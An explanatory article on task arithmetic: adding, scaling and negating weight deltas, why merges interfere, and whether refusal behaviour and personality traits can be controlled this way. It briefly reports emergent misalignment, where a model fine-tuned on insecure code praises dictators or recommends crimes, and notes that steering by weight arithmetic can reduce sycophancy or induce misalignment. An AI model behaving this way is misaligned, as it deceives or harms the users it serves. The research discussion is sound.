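# Safety behaviour as a direction in model weights, and when merging traits by arithmetic fails

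## Weight changes as vectors, and three meanings of "linear"

Task arithmetic edits a neural network by adding and subtracting changes to its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers have used it on image classifiers and language models to combine skills, remove unwanted habits, and turn personality traits up or down. The same method may suit safety behaviour, because training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by changing its weights. Perhaps one could strengthen that change, protect it, or copy it into another model. People usually express this hope with the word "linear", which covers several claims that differ in strength and need different evidence.

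### Weights, fine-tuning and activations

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes these probabilities by passing numbers through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of weights. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same until the model is trained again. Pre-training sets the weights by having the model predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them using a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as solved maths problems or harmful requests paired with refusals.

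Researchers speak of "directions" in both activations and weights. An activation direction is a pattern in the model's internal state while it processes text, whereas a weight direction is a way of changing the model itself. Removing the same directions from activations and from weight updates can have different effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small set of directions from one model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, and the model never developed the broad bad behaviour. Removing them from the weight updates instead had no effect.

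Fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common alternative that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called the adapter. For a table W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the adapter is a tall matrix B and a wide matrix A whose product BA has the same shape as W. At rank 16, the setting used in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026), B and A together hold 128,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in W. The product BA is the change in the weights, so any arithmetic has to act on BA rather than on B and A separately. Doubling both B and A quadruples the change. Adding two adapters factor by factor, as (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), introduces the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which are not part of either adapter's change.

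### The delta and the merge

Write all the weights of a model as one long vector θ. The delta, which most papers call a task vector, is what fine-tuning added:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

A merge adds one or more deltas back to the base, each multiplied by a coefficient α:

θ = θ_base + Σ αᵢτᵢ

Real deltas have billions of entries, but three are enough to show the operations. Suppose the base weights are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and fine-tuning on one task moves them to (2.3, −1.0, 0.1). The delta is τ_a = (0.3, 0, −0.4). Its norm, the distance it moves the weights, is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Suppose a second task gives τ_b = (0.1, 0.2, 0.4).

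| Operation | What one adds to the base | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Apply τ_a in full | (0.3, 0, −0.4) | (2.3, −1.0, 0.1) |
| Scale τ_a by 0.5 | (0.15, 0, −0.2) | (2.15, −1.0, 0.3) |
| Negate τ_a | (−0.3, 0, 0.4) | (1.7, −1.0, 0.9) |
| Add τ_a and τ_b | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | (2.4, −0.8, 0.5) |

In the last row, the third weight keeps its original value because τ_a lowers it by 0.4 and τ_b raises it by the same amount. The merge loses something from each task if both depended on that weight, and loses nothing if neither did, but we can't tell which is the case from the vectors alone.

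The "base" in the formula is the model that fine-tuning started from, which need not be a raw pre-trained model. Every delta in a merge must have the same base. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) compared deltas for eight tasks from two versions of CLIP, an image-text matching model, that were pre-trained with different settings. Mixing deltas from the two versions greatly reduced performance. According to Song and Zheng's *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a shared base helps because each hidden unit keeps roughly the role that pre-training gave it, so the same position in two deltas refers to the same thing.

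### Where the idea came from

Researchers were combining weights before they described weight changes as vectors. Song and Zheng trace the practice to two findings from 2018: low-loss paths connect separately trained networks, and averaging several checkpoints from one training run gives a network that generalises better. In December 2022, Ilharco and colleagues proposed in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* that one could do arithmetic on the weight change from fine-tuning, here called a delta. They tried adding deltas to combine tasks, negating a delta to remove a behaviour, and combining deltas to complete analogies. If task A is to B as C is to D, the delta for D can be estimated as τ_D ≈ τ_C + τ_B − τ_A, and applying this estimate can improve performance on D without any training data from D.

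Most of the work on safety builds on their negation experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic comments, computed the delta, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's performance on ordinary text barely changed. The procedure deliberately makes a model worse to find the direction of the harmful change, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. This assumes that the opposite of a harmful change is beneficial, which the definition of a delta does not guarantee.

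For addition, they used image classifiers. Merges of two tasks kept on average 98.9% of the specialist models' accuracy, and merges of all eight kept 91.2%. These early results come from systems much simpler than current language models, and later figures vary widely. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tested plain addition as a baseline for a newer method, on several CLIP and T5 models. The merged models kept between about 77% and 91% of the specialists' accuracy, depending on the starting model.

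An average like this also hides how the loss is distributed across tasks. A merge that keeps 91.2% of performance on average across eight tasks might keep all of it on seven and under 30% on the eighth. That may be tolerable if the eighth task is reading house numbers, but less so if it is safety.

Later work has refined the negation idea. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes the model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and takes the difference between the two deltas. Both start from the same base, which cancels, so the direction is θ₊ − θ₋. Changes common to both fine-tunes, such as those caused by the style of the training examples, should largely cancel too. The method reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it could also induce misalignment. In a post on the same work, the researchers caution that the method may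 suppress only the kinds of misalignment that people can already detect, and that it is unclear how far its effects generalise.

### Scalable, separable, additive

The claim that a trait is linear in weight space can mean three things. It can mean that the trait is scalable, so it grows as the coefficient of one delta increases and shrinks or reverses when the coefficient is smaller or negative. It can mean that the trait is separable, with its own direction or subspace (a set of directions) that one can change without changing the model's other abilities. Or it can mean that the trait's delta is additive with another delta, so the effect of applying both is the sum of their separate effects.

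Scalability has the most direct evidence, since testing it only requires varying a coefficient and observing the effect. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trains adapters for the Big Five personality traits and reports that simple arithmetic on the adapters can amplify, invert and combine the traits. *Personality Vector* (2025) similarly uses merging to control a trait's strength continuously.

But a trait can scale perfectly without being separable from other traits. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and its tendency to refuse is w₁ + w₂ while its coding skill is 5 − (w₁ + w₂). Refusal rises smoothly along the direction (1, 1) and falls smoothly in the opposite direction. However, every change that adds a point of refusal removes a point of coding skill, whatever its direction, because both traits depend only on w₁ + w₂.

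Real models show something similar, though less tidily. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) restricted later fine-tuning updates to the directions along which alignment training had changed the weights most. Useful updates produced more skill in these directions than in random ones, but harmful updates also produced more harm, so the directions were not specific to safety.

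Separability does not guarantee additivity. Suppose the same two weights start at zero, but refusal is w₁(1 − w₂) and coding skill is w₂. The delta (1, 0) raises refusal from 0 to 1 and leaves coding unchanged. The delta (0, 1) raises coding from 0 to 1 and leaves refusal unchanged. Testing each delta alone would therefore show no interference. Applying both gives weights of (1, 1), because weight changes always add exactly. Coding is then 1, but refusal is 0 instead of the 1 that adding the separate effects would give.

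A formula makes the comparison precise. For some measure m of behaviour, such as the refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts, two deltas are additive when

m(θ_base + τ_a + τ_b) − m(θ_base) = [m(θ_base + τ_a) − m(θ_base)] + [m(θ_base + τ_b) − m(θ_base)]

The two brackets on the right are the main effects, which are the effects of each delta alone. The cross-term is the joint effect minus the sum of the main effects. In the example, the main effects on refusal are 1 and 0 and the joint effect is 0, so the cross-term is −1. "Interference" means a nonzero cross-term, and it is always defined relative to a particular measure, such as refusal.

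People often use the word more loosely, for any merge with disappointing results. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026) merges two maths deltas, one for number theory and one for counting and probability. Before the merge, the number-theory gain had a z-score (its size relative to chance variation) of +3.41. Adding the counting delta at coefficient 0.5 reduced it to +2.65, and at coefficient 1.0 it fell to −0.74, so the gain was gone. Doubling the coefficient made the loss more than five times as large, so the loss was not proportional to the coefficient. But these numbers do not prove a cross-term. If the counting delta lowers number theory by the same amount when applied alone, then the effects do sum, and the merge fails because the counting delta itself harms number theory. Telling the two explanations apart requires the score for the counting delta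 alone.

Zhu and colleagues make that comparison in their experiment. They run the model with each delta alone, use those runs to predict the combined effect, and measure how far the merged model departs from the prediction. The size of the departure depends on the prompts as well as the deltas, so a claim that two deltas are additive must specify the inputs.

Additivity does not imply scalability either. Suppose refusal is w₁² + w₂ and the starting weights are (0, 0). The deltas (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise refusal by 1, and together they raise it by 2, as additivity requires. If the trait scaled, reversing the first delta would lower refusal by 1, but it raises refusal by 1 because (−1)² is also 1. A successful merge at coefficient 1 therefore does not show that subtracting one of its deltas would undo that delta's effect.

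### Why safety is a hard case

Making a model more extraverted makes it more extraverted in most conversations, and many other traits work the same way. Safety behaviour, by contrast, depends on what the user asks. The model should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour but readily explain how to kill a frozen computer process, although the two requests share much of their vocabulary.

As a heavily simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score exceeds zero, and that the poisoning request scores 2 and the computer question −1. The model correctly refuses the first and answers the second. Adding a delta raises every score by 1.5 times the delta's coefficient. At coefficient 1 the scores are 3.5 and 0.5, and the model refuses both. At coefficient −2 they are −1 and −4, and it answers both. The tendency to refuse scales with the coefficient throughout, but safety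 does not, because it is best at intermediate values and gets worse in either direction.

A test made up only of harmful requests can therefore mislead, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and so does a model too damaged to produce a usable answer. The obvious remedy is to mix safe and unsafe requests. For one of their prompt sets, Zhu and colleagues drew 30 safe and 30 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a collection made to catch exaggerated refusal. A model that refused all sixty would behave correctly on only half of them. Ponkshe and colleagues instead report two scores, one for the harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests and one for accuracy on school maths problems. Together, these scores reveal a loss of general ability, but they would miss a model that can still do maths yet refuses the question about the frozen process, because no maths problem looks dangerous.

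Refusal is also only part of safety. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad data produces broadly harmful behaviour. Nadaf recounts that a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. A refusal rate can miss this change in the model's disposition entirely, because the questions may contain no harmful request to refuse. Nadaf therefore has a second model grade free-form answers for both alignment and coherence, and counts an answer as misaligned only if it is coherent enough to be meaningful.

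A "safety vector" is a delta meant to carry safety behaviour, typically the weights of an aligned model minus those of its unaligned predecessor. But a delta includes everything that changed between the two models, and alignment training usually teaches helpfulness and honesty alongside harmlessness. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also study a second delta, from fine-tuning the unaligned model only on responses labelled safe. This narrows the training but does not show that the resulting delta contains only safety behaviour.

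## Why adding weight changes can work, and where the approximation ends

A network's output is a complicated function of its weights, because each layer multiplies numbers that earlier layers have already multiplied, so it isn't obvious that adding two deltas should produce a model with both skills. Part of the explanation is that any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the effects of small weight changes approximately add. This argument doesn't establish how short the distance has to be, or whether fine-tuning stays within it.

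### The second-order expansion

Let f(θ) be one output of the model on one fixed prompt, such as its raw score for beginning the answer with a refusal. Let g be the gradient of f at the base weights, which lists how fast f changes as each weight moves on its own. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. For a small change δ in the weights,

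f(θ_base + δ) ≈ f(θ_base) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Substituting δ = α_aτ_a + α_bτ_b and multiplying out gives the change in the output:

α_a gᵀτ_a + α_b gᵀτ_b + ½α_a² τ_aᵀHτ_a + ½α_b² τ_bᵀHτ_b + α_aα_b τ_aᵀHτ_b

The two terms with g are first-order, and they add. The two terms with a squared coefficient each involve only one delta, so they belong to the main effects, but they can make a trait respond nonlinearly to its coefficient even when no other delta is present. Only α_aα_b τ_aᵀHτ_b contains both deltas, so it is the entire cross-term to second order.

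A network with two weights, y = w₂·w₁·x, shows how this works. Both weights and the input x equal 1, so the output is 1. One delta raises w₁ by 0.2 and the other raises w₂ by 0.3.

| | w₁ change alone | w₂ change alone | Both | Additive prediction | Cross-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deltas | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| Both deltas doubled | 1.40 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0.24 |

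Doubling the deltas doubles the main effects, from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, but quadruples the cross-term. Smaller coefficients therefore make a merge closer to additive, but they also weaken the main effects.

The two deltas in this example, (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.3), are orthogonal and change different weights. They still interact, because the off-diagonal entries of H are 1, which gives τ_aᵀHτ_b = 0.2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.06. Deltas for different tasks are often nearly orthogonal in practice, but orthogonality guarantees that deltas don't interfere only if H is a multiple of the identity.

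The length of a delta matters as well as its angle. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) found in *DisTaC* that raising the learning rate tenfold made an image model's deltas five to seven times longer. To second order, lengthening one delta by that factor enlarges its cross-term with every other delta by the same factor, and also increases its own unwanted effects on other tasks.

The second-order expansion is exact for the two-weight network because its third derivatives are all zero. A network with three weights in a row has a third-order term, and a language model has dozens of layers in which one delta can change the inputs that another delta's weights multiply.

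### Additive in scores, but not in rates

Whether two deltas add also depends on what you measure. Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a raw score called a logit. The logit starts at −2, and each of two deltas raises it by 1.5.

With neither delta, the refusal rate is 12%, which is a logit of −2. Either delta alone raises the logit to −0.5 and the rate to 38%, and both together raise the logit to 1 and the rate to 73%. Each delta alone adds 26 percentage points, so adding the two increases predicts a rate of 64%. The cross-term is therefore about +9 points on the refusal rate, even though it is zero on the logit.

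When the logit starts at 0, the two deltas together instead raise the refusal rate by less than the sum of their separate effects. Either delta alone raises it from 50% to 82%, and both raise it to 95%, while adding the two increases would give an impossible 114%. The same two deltas therefore seem to reinforce each other on a request that the model usually answers and to interfere with each other on a request that it refuses half the time.

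Whether to use refusal rates or logits depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to release a merged model needs the refusal rate, because refusals are what users experience. But a cross-term in refusal rates is not enough to show that the deltas interact inside the model, because the S-shaped curve that converts logits to probabilities can produce one by itself.

### Averaging two trained networks

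The expansion describes what happens close to the base. Researchers first tested how far one can move from it by averaging trained networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of an image classifier on the same task, but with the images randomly ordered and distorted in different ways. They mixed the two sets of weights in 30 proportions, from all of one copy to all of the other, and measured the error of each mixture. The error barrier is the highest error among these mixtures minus the average error of the two copies. They counted the copies as linearly connected when the barrier was below 2%.

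Mixing the weights of copies trained separately from random initial weights mostly failed. For every network except a small one that recognises handwritten digits, some mixture on the line between the two copies did no better than random guessing. Copies that first shared some training did much better. The drop in performance between them disappeared when ResNet-20, a small image network, had completed 3% of its training before the split, and when the larger ResNet-50 had completed 20%. Copies that split later normally have less time to drift apart, so for two of the networks, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies a full-length training run after the split, and the results were the same.

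Two fine-tuned versions of a language model share the whole of pre-training, which is why Song and Zheng call the common starting point the most important condition for merging. They also give a bound on the loss (the quantity that training reduces) of an averaged model:

loss(average) − average of the two losses ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. The squared distance is again the second-order term, so doubling the distance between the two models allows four times as much excess loss.

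Connectivity gives only limited support to task arithmetic, because it concerns two solutions to the same task and a merge usually combines different tasks. A maths specialist and a safety specialist have unequal losses on both tasks, so the definition does not apply to them. The bound can also hold for a merged model that performs badly. If the safety specialist has a loss of 0.1 on refusals and the maths specialist has a loss of 2.1, averaging their weights could give a model with a loss of 1.1, which has no excess over the mean of the two losses but still refuses badly.

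Averaging two specialists gives the weights θ_base + ½τ_a + ½τ_b. Adding both deltas in full moves twice as far from the base in the same direction, so the second-order cross-term is four times as large. A flat loss along the line between the specialists is therefore weak evidence that their sum will work.

### Linear fine-tuning and weight disentanglement

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found that higher-order terms matter when CLIP, an image-text model, is fine-tuned on image classification. If fine-tuning moved the weights so little that only the first-order terms mattered, those terms would be enough to explain task arithmetic. To test this, they applied the delta from each of eight tasks to a linearised model, which computes f(θ_base) + gᵀτ and leaves out every higher-order term. The linearised specialists would have matched the ordinary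 ones if fine-tuning had been linear, but their accuracy was much lower.

They then tried fine-tuning the linearised model directly, a procedure known as tangent-space fine-tuning. This lets training find deltas that work without the higher-order terms. For the smaller of their CLIP models, merging all eight deltas gave these averages:

| How the deltas were made and applied | Accuracy of the merged model | Share of the specialists' accuracy |
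|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, ordinary model | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised model | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning, linearised model | 76.5% | 85.4% |

Linearising after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the merged model's absolute accuracy, although the model kept a larger share of the accuracy of its specialists, which were themselves weaker. Tangent-space fine-tuning improved both measures and also made negation more effective. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted each task's delta as strongly as they could while keeping 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task. Average accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 10.9% with tangent-space deltas, compared with 24.0% with ordinary ones.

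The bottom row of the table shows that a skill can suffer from the other deltas in a merge even when their effects add perfectly. A linearised model has no cross-term in its outputs, because gᵀ(τ_a + τ_b) always equals gᵀτ_a + gᵀτ_b, but it still lost about 15% of the specialists' accuracy when eight deltas were merged. The loss must come from the main effects. The delta for satellite images, for example, also shifts the model's scores on house numbers. Seven such shifts accumulate on every task, and one shared coefficient has to suit all eight.

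What does protect it is a stronger property, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. They assume that each task t has its own set of inputs D_t and that these sets do not overlap. The model is disentangled if its output splits into separate pieces:

f(x; θ_base + Σ α_tτ_t) = Σ g_t(x; α_tτ_t) + g₀(x)

In this formula g_t is a function, not the gradient. It must be zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ must be zero for every input inside any of the sets. So on a photograph of a car, the merged model behaves as if the car delta were the only one present, and on an image that belongs to no task, it behaves like the base model. The definition allows g_t to be nonlinear in the coefficient, as long as the other deltas don't affect it.

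They tested how close CLIP comes to this ideal by comparing the merged model with each single-delta model on that delta's own inputs and counting how often the predicted class differed. This disentanglement error was small for coefficients near zero and grew when both coefficients exceeded 1. The error measures more than the cross-term, because it also rises if the second delta has a main effect on the first task's images. It can also miss an interaction that changes the scores but not the top class.

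Pre-training seems to create the property that lets weight changes be added successfully. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture from random weights, the eight specialist models averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the model merged from all eight scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. Fine-tuning in the tangent space did not fix this. Linearised outputs contain no cross-terms between deltas, so the failure must come from each delta changing the model's outputs on other tasks' inputs.

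For linearised models, there is a fairly concrete explanation of how a delta can affect only inputs from its own task. Training on an example x′ moves the weights along the gradient at x′, which changes the output at another input x in proportion to the overlap between the gradients at x and x′. If the gradients for satellite images hardly overlap with those for cars, training on one barely changes the outputs for the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that effects were concentrated in this way in CLIP for these two tasks. The gradients for the requests about the neighbour and the frozen process probably overlap much more, but their experiments did not test such a case.

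*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that weight disentanglement describes the desired result without explaining what causes it. The paper proves that a property of the model, abbreviated TFS, is sufficient for disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. TFS is hard to enforce, so the proposed method encourages orthogonality instead, and this improved several kinds of task arithmetic in the paper's experiments. Orthogonality may be a useful sign of disentanglement here, but the two-weight network shows that it does not rule out interaction in general.

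### Cross-task linearity

A model's final output may hide what happens inside it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at the activations in each layer instead. They took two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks, and compared the activations of the averaged model with the average of the two models' activations. Cross-task linearity means that these nearly agree at every layer ℓ and for every mixing proportion α between 0 and 1:

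f^(ℓ)(αθ_a + (1 − α)θ_b) ≈ α f^(ℓ)(θ_a) + (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(θ_b)

They found that the activation vectors agreed closely in direction and length for small image networks, larger vision transformers and T5, a text model. The agreement held even for pairs that are not connected in the sense of Frankle and colleagues, because activations can mix smoothly when the loss on a task does not stay constant.

Mixing two models is an easier test of the approximation than adding their deltas. In the two-weight network, the midpoint between the weights (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.3) is (1.1, 1.15). Its output is 1.265, which is 0.015 above the average of the two endpoints' outputs. The error from adding both deltas in full was 0.06, four times as large.

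Zhou and colleagues therefore checked the arithmetic as well. Adding two deltas, each at coefficient 0.4, gave roughly the average of the activations that each delta produces alone at 0.8. For negation, they averaged the activations of a model with a delta added at 0.4 and one with the same delta subtracted, and roughly recovered the base model's activations. Together, the two checks limit the size of the cross-term τ_aᵀHτ_b. If activations change almost linearly along each delta and along the line from one delta to the other, the second-order algebra implies that the cross-term should be small.

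The room for error depends on how close the match is and which part of the activations matters. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.995 can still differ by a component at right angles that is about 10% as long as the vector. If refusal depends on a small component of the activations, a discrepancy of that size could affect it a great deal, and an average over the whole vector would not reveal the problem.

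The paper also uses a theorem to link cross-task linearity to weight disentanglement, but the theorem gives only part of what disentanglement requires. It writes the merged output as a sum of one function per delta, but doesn't show that each function is zero outside its own task's inputs, which is the property that keeps one skill from interfering with another. The theorem also rests on the conjecture that if models A and B satisfy cross-task linearity, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. It needs a stronger assumption as the number of deltas grows. To cover a merge of eight deltas at some coefficient, cross-task linearity has to hold at nine times that coefficient.

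In their experiments on a small image network, cross-task linearity was stronger with more pre-training and with fine-tuning data more like the pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks had less influence. Their partial theoretical analysis suggests that the effect depends on the flatness of the loss and the distance between the fine-tuned weights. This matches the expansion, where the cross-term is small when H is small or the deltas are short.

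### When addition and negation provably work

All this evidence comes from models that were already trained. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to prove in advance which merges succeed, without assuming that the model is linear in its weights. To make a proof possible, they studied simple tasks on a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a string of tokens, and the answer depends only on whether a pattern μ occurs more often than its opposite −μ.

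The relation between two tasks then comes down to one number, the overlap c = μ₁ᵀμ₂, which lies between −1 and 1. Tasks are aligned if c is positive, irrelevant to each other if c is zero, and contradictory if c is negative. Li and colleagues study the merge θ_base + τ₁ + ατ₂, with the first delta always at full strength, and prove the following:

- Irrelevant tasks: the merge performs both if α is at least about 1. If α is zero or negative, it performs the first task and not the second.
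- Aligned tasks: the merge performs both if α is at least about 1 − c, so the closer the tasks, the less of the second delta it needs. Removing the second task while keeping the first is possible only when the overlap is not too large.
- Contradictory tasks: no value of α gives low error on both. A negative α of limited size removes the second task and keeps the first.

Very large coefficients cause trouble even for irrelevant tasks, because the guaranteed error on the first task grows with the size of α.

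Li and colleagues tested the pattern with a vision transformer that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green and varied the correlation between colour and parity to make the two tasks aligned, irrelevant or contradictory. For each pair of tasks, they searched for the best coefficient on the second delta.

| Relation between tasks | Aim for task 2 | Best coefficient | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
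|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Keep | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Irrelevant | Remove | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | Keep | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Aligned | Remove | 0.0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | Keep | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Contradictory | Remove | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

For the aligned pair, the best attempt at removal was to leave out the second delta, but the model still scored 90.5% on the second task because the first delta had already taught it that task. In the last row, the model scored 5% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy this far below chance shows that the model has not forgotten the task, since reversing its answers would make almost all of them correct.

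They also prove that a suitable combination of weight changes can handle a new task whose pattern partly overlaps with those of the old tasks. In the corresponding experiment, combining the changes with coefficients of 1.2 and −0.6 gave 91.7% accuracy on a third colour arrangement. The two specialist models scored 88.1% and 45.1% on it, and a model trained on it directly scored 92.2%.

The language experiment used Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*. Subtracting a delta for the first Harry Potter book reduced overlap between the model's text and that book by 37%. It also reduced overlap with the second Harry Potter book by 35% and with *Pride and Prejudice* by 15%. The side effect was larger for the more similar book, as the theory predicts for aligned tasks. If a harmful habit and a useful skill are aligned in this sense,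 subtracting one will also remove some of the other.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

Language models easily meet the condition of a shared, heavily pre-trained base, since their pre-training is far longer than any in the experiments on image networks. The proof by Li and colleagues does not use this condition. It lets fine-tuning start from small random weights, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that merges of real vision transformers fail completely when fine-tuning starts from random weights. The one-layer theory therefore explains how related patterns help or hinder each other, but not what pre-training contributes.

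Whether the deltas are short enough has to be tested, because the cross-term depends on H as well as on their norm. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, but the test does not require the whole matrix. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of single and joint deltas captures the cross-term directly, together with the higher-order terms. CLIP did not fine-tune linearly, and we cannot assume that a language model does. Tangent-space fine-tuning does not help with existing safety-tuned models, because their deltas come from ordinary training.

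The assumption that safety fits worst is that tasks have separate inputs. Satellite photographs and pictures of cars are separate sets of inputs, but a request for malware is both a coding request and a harmful one. Weight disentanglement would require the model to answer that request as if only the coding delta had been added, and also as if only the safety delta had been added. No model can do both when the two deltas produce different answers. Training a model to answer every coding request and training it to refuse some of them may be closer to the case of contradictory tasks, for which Li and colleagues prove that no coefficient satisfies both tasks.

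The theory also covers only a single output, while a language model generates hundreds of tokens, each dependent on the ones before it. A small shift in the first token's logits can turn "Sure" into "Sorry" and change everything after it. Even when two deltas add almost perfectly in the logits, the finished answer may therefore change abruptly. Neither cross-task linearity in T5 nor the experiment with novels tests this for refusals, or for a trait that runs through a whole conversation. Amplifying a trait can also make the approximation less accurate, because it usually means raising a coefficient above 1, where CLIP's disentanglement error began to grow.

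## Scaling, reversing and combining personality traits

Personality traits are a demanding test for weight arithmetic because a trait such as warmth has to last through a whole conversation. Most researchers in this area use the Big Five traits, which psychologists commonly use to describe human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Each trait runs from low to high, so researchers can test whether changing a coefficient moves a model along that range. The five are only loosely correlated in people, which makes them reasonable candidates for separate controls.

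### Two ways to build a trait delta

*Personality Vector*, a paper from the 2025 EMNLP conference on language processing, starts from a pre-trained model, makes an ordinary delta for each Big Five trait, and merges it into other models. The researchers wanted to control several traits at once, since people differ in which traits they have and how strong those traits are.

Such a delta includes everything that fine-tuning changed. If the examples of extraverted speech are also short and full of exclamation marks, raising the coefficient will amplify those habits along with the extraversion.

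*Persona Cartography* (July 2026) deals with part of this problem by training each of the Big Five traits in both directions. Each trait has one adapter that raises it, called an amplifier, and one that lowers it, called a suppressor. An eleventh adapter serves as a control. The researchers made all eleven by character training, which shapes a model's personality to fit a written description. AI companies use similar methods. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic has confirmed that it trained its Claude models to follow a document describing their character.

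The descriptions for the ten trait adapters are fairly simple. Each tells the model that it is high (or low) on one trait and does not vary on the other four. Training then has two stages:

1. A larger "teacher" model, GLM-4.5-Air, writes two answers to each question, one that fits the description and one that does not. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the adapter to make the first answer more likely relative to the second.
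2. The model writes reflections on its own character and holds conversations with itself, and ordinary fine-tuning on these texts reinforces the trait.

In an earlier version, the teacher wrote only the preferred answer and the model being trained wrote the other. Having the teacher write both made the traits less correlated and helped amplifiers and suppressors push in opposite directions. This is probably because two answers from one model differ mainly in the trait, whereas answers from two models also differ in style and quality. Replacing the teacher with DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the adapters little.

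The researchers trained adapters for six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. They measured traits in two ways. A separate language model, calibrated against a panel of judges that humans had validated, scored the text that each model produced. A multiple-choice questionnaire called TRAIT measured how the model describes itself. The two measurements can differ because the training teaches the model both to show the trait and to describe itself as having it, and a model might learn the self-description better than the behaviour.

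The researchers ran the full set of tests only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the other five models, they mostly ran TRAIT and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. The evidence that scaling works across model families is therefore mostly about self-description.

### Turning one trait up, down and around

All ten adapters changed their target trait in Llama, both in the model's writing and in its questionnaire answers, and each changed its target trait more than the other traits. Across the six models, the target trait rose or fell "largely monotonically" as the coefficient increased. This supports scalability, but it doesn't show that traits change in proportion to the coefficient. For example, a trait that rose by two points between coefficients 0 and 1, and by half a point between 1 and 2, would still be monotonic.

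The judge's scale runs from −4 to 4. Unmodified Llama scores about 2 for openness, so an amplifier can raise the score by at most about 2 points, while a suppressor can lower it by about 6. An amplifier may therefore seem weaker than its suppressor only because the scale stops at 4.

Adding an amplifier with a negative coefficient suppressed the trait, and adding a suppressor with a negative coefficient amplified it. The clearest case comes from Gemma-3-27B, a Google model whose responses become increasingly frustrated when a user keeps asking it to solve an impossible puzzle. One response included "I am tired" and pleas for help in capital letters. Over eight turns of such conversations, the neuroticism amplifier increased the frustration and the suppressor reduced it. The reversed amplifier had a similar effect to the suppressor, although the two adapters were trained separately.

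That is stronger evidence for a usable direction than subtracting a toxic delta from GPT-2, which was meant only to remove a behaviour, because here the same delta could move the model to either side of its starting point. The result depends on the training recipe, though. When the researchers flattened each adapter into one long vector, every amplifier had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor, so the two pointed in partly opposite directions. In the components along which the adapters varied most, amplifiers and suppressors lay on opposite sides of the unmodified model. Adapters trained without the teacher's paired answers did not show this second pattern.

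The researchers also tested whether a trait lasts over conversations of 15 turns. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) lowered Llama's openness at first, but the effect faded. The openness adapter and a method that limits the model's activations both kept the trait low throughout. The researchers did not match the strength of the three methods and ran only 20 conversations for each, so the comparison is better evidence that the adapter's effect persists than of which method is best.

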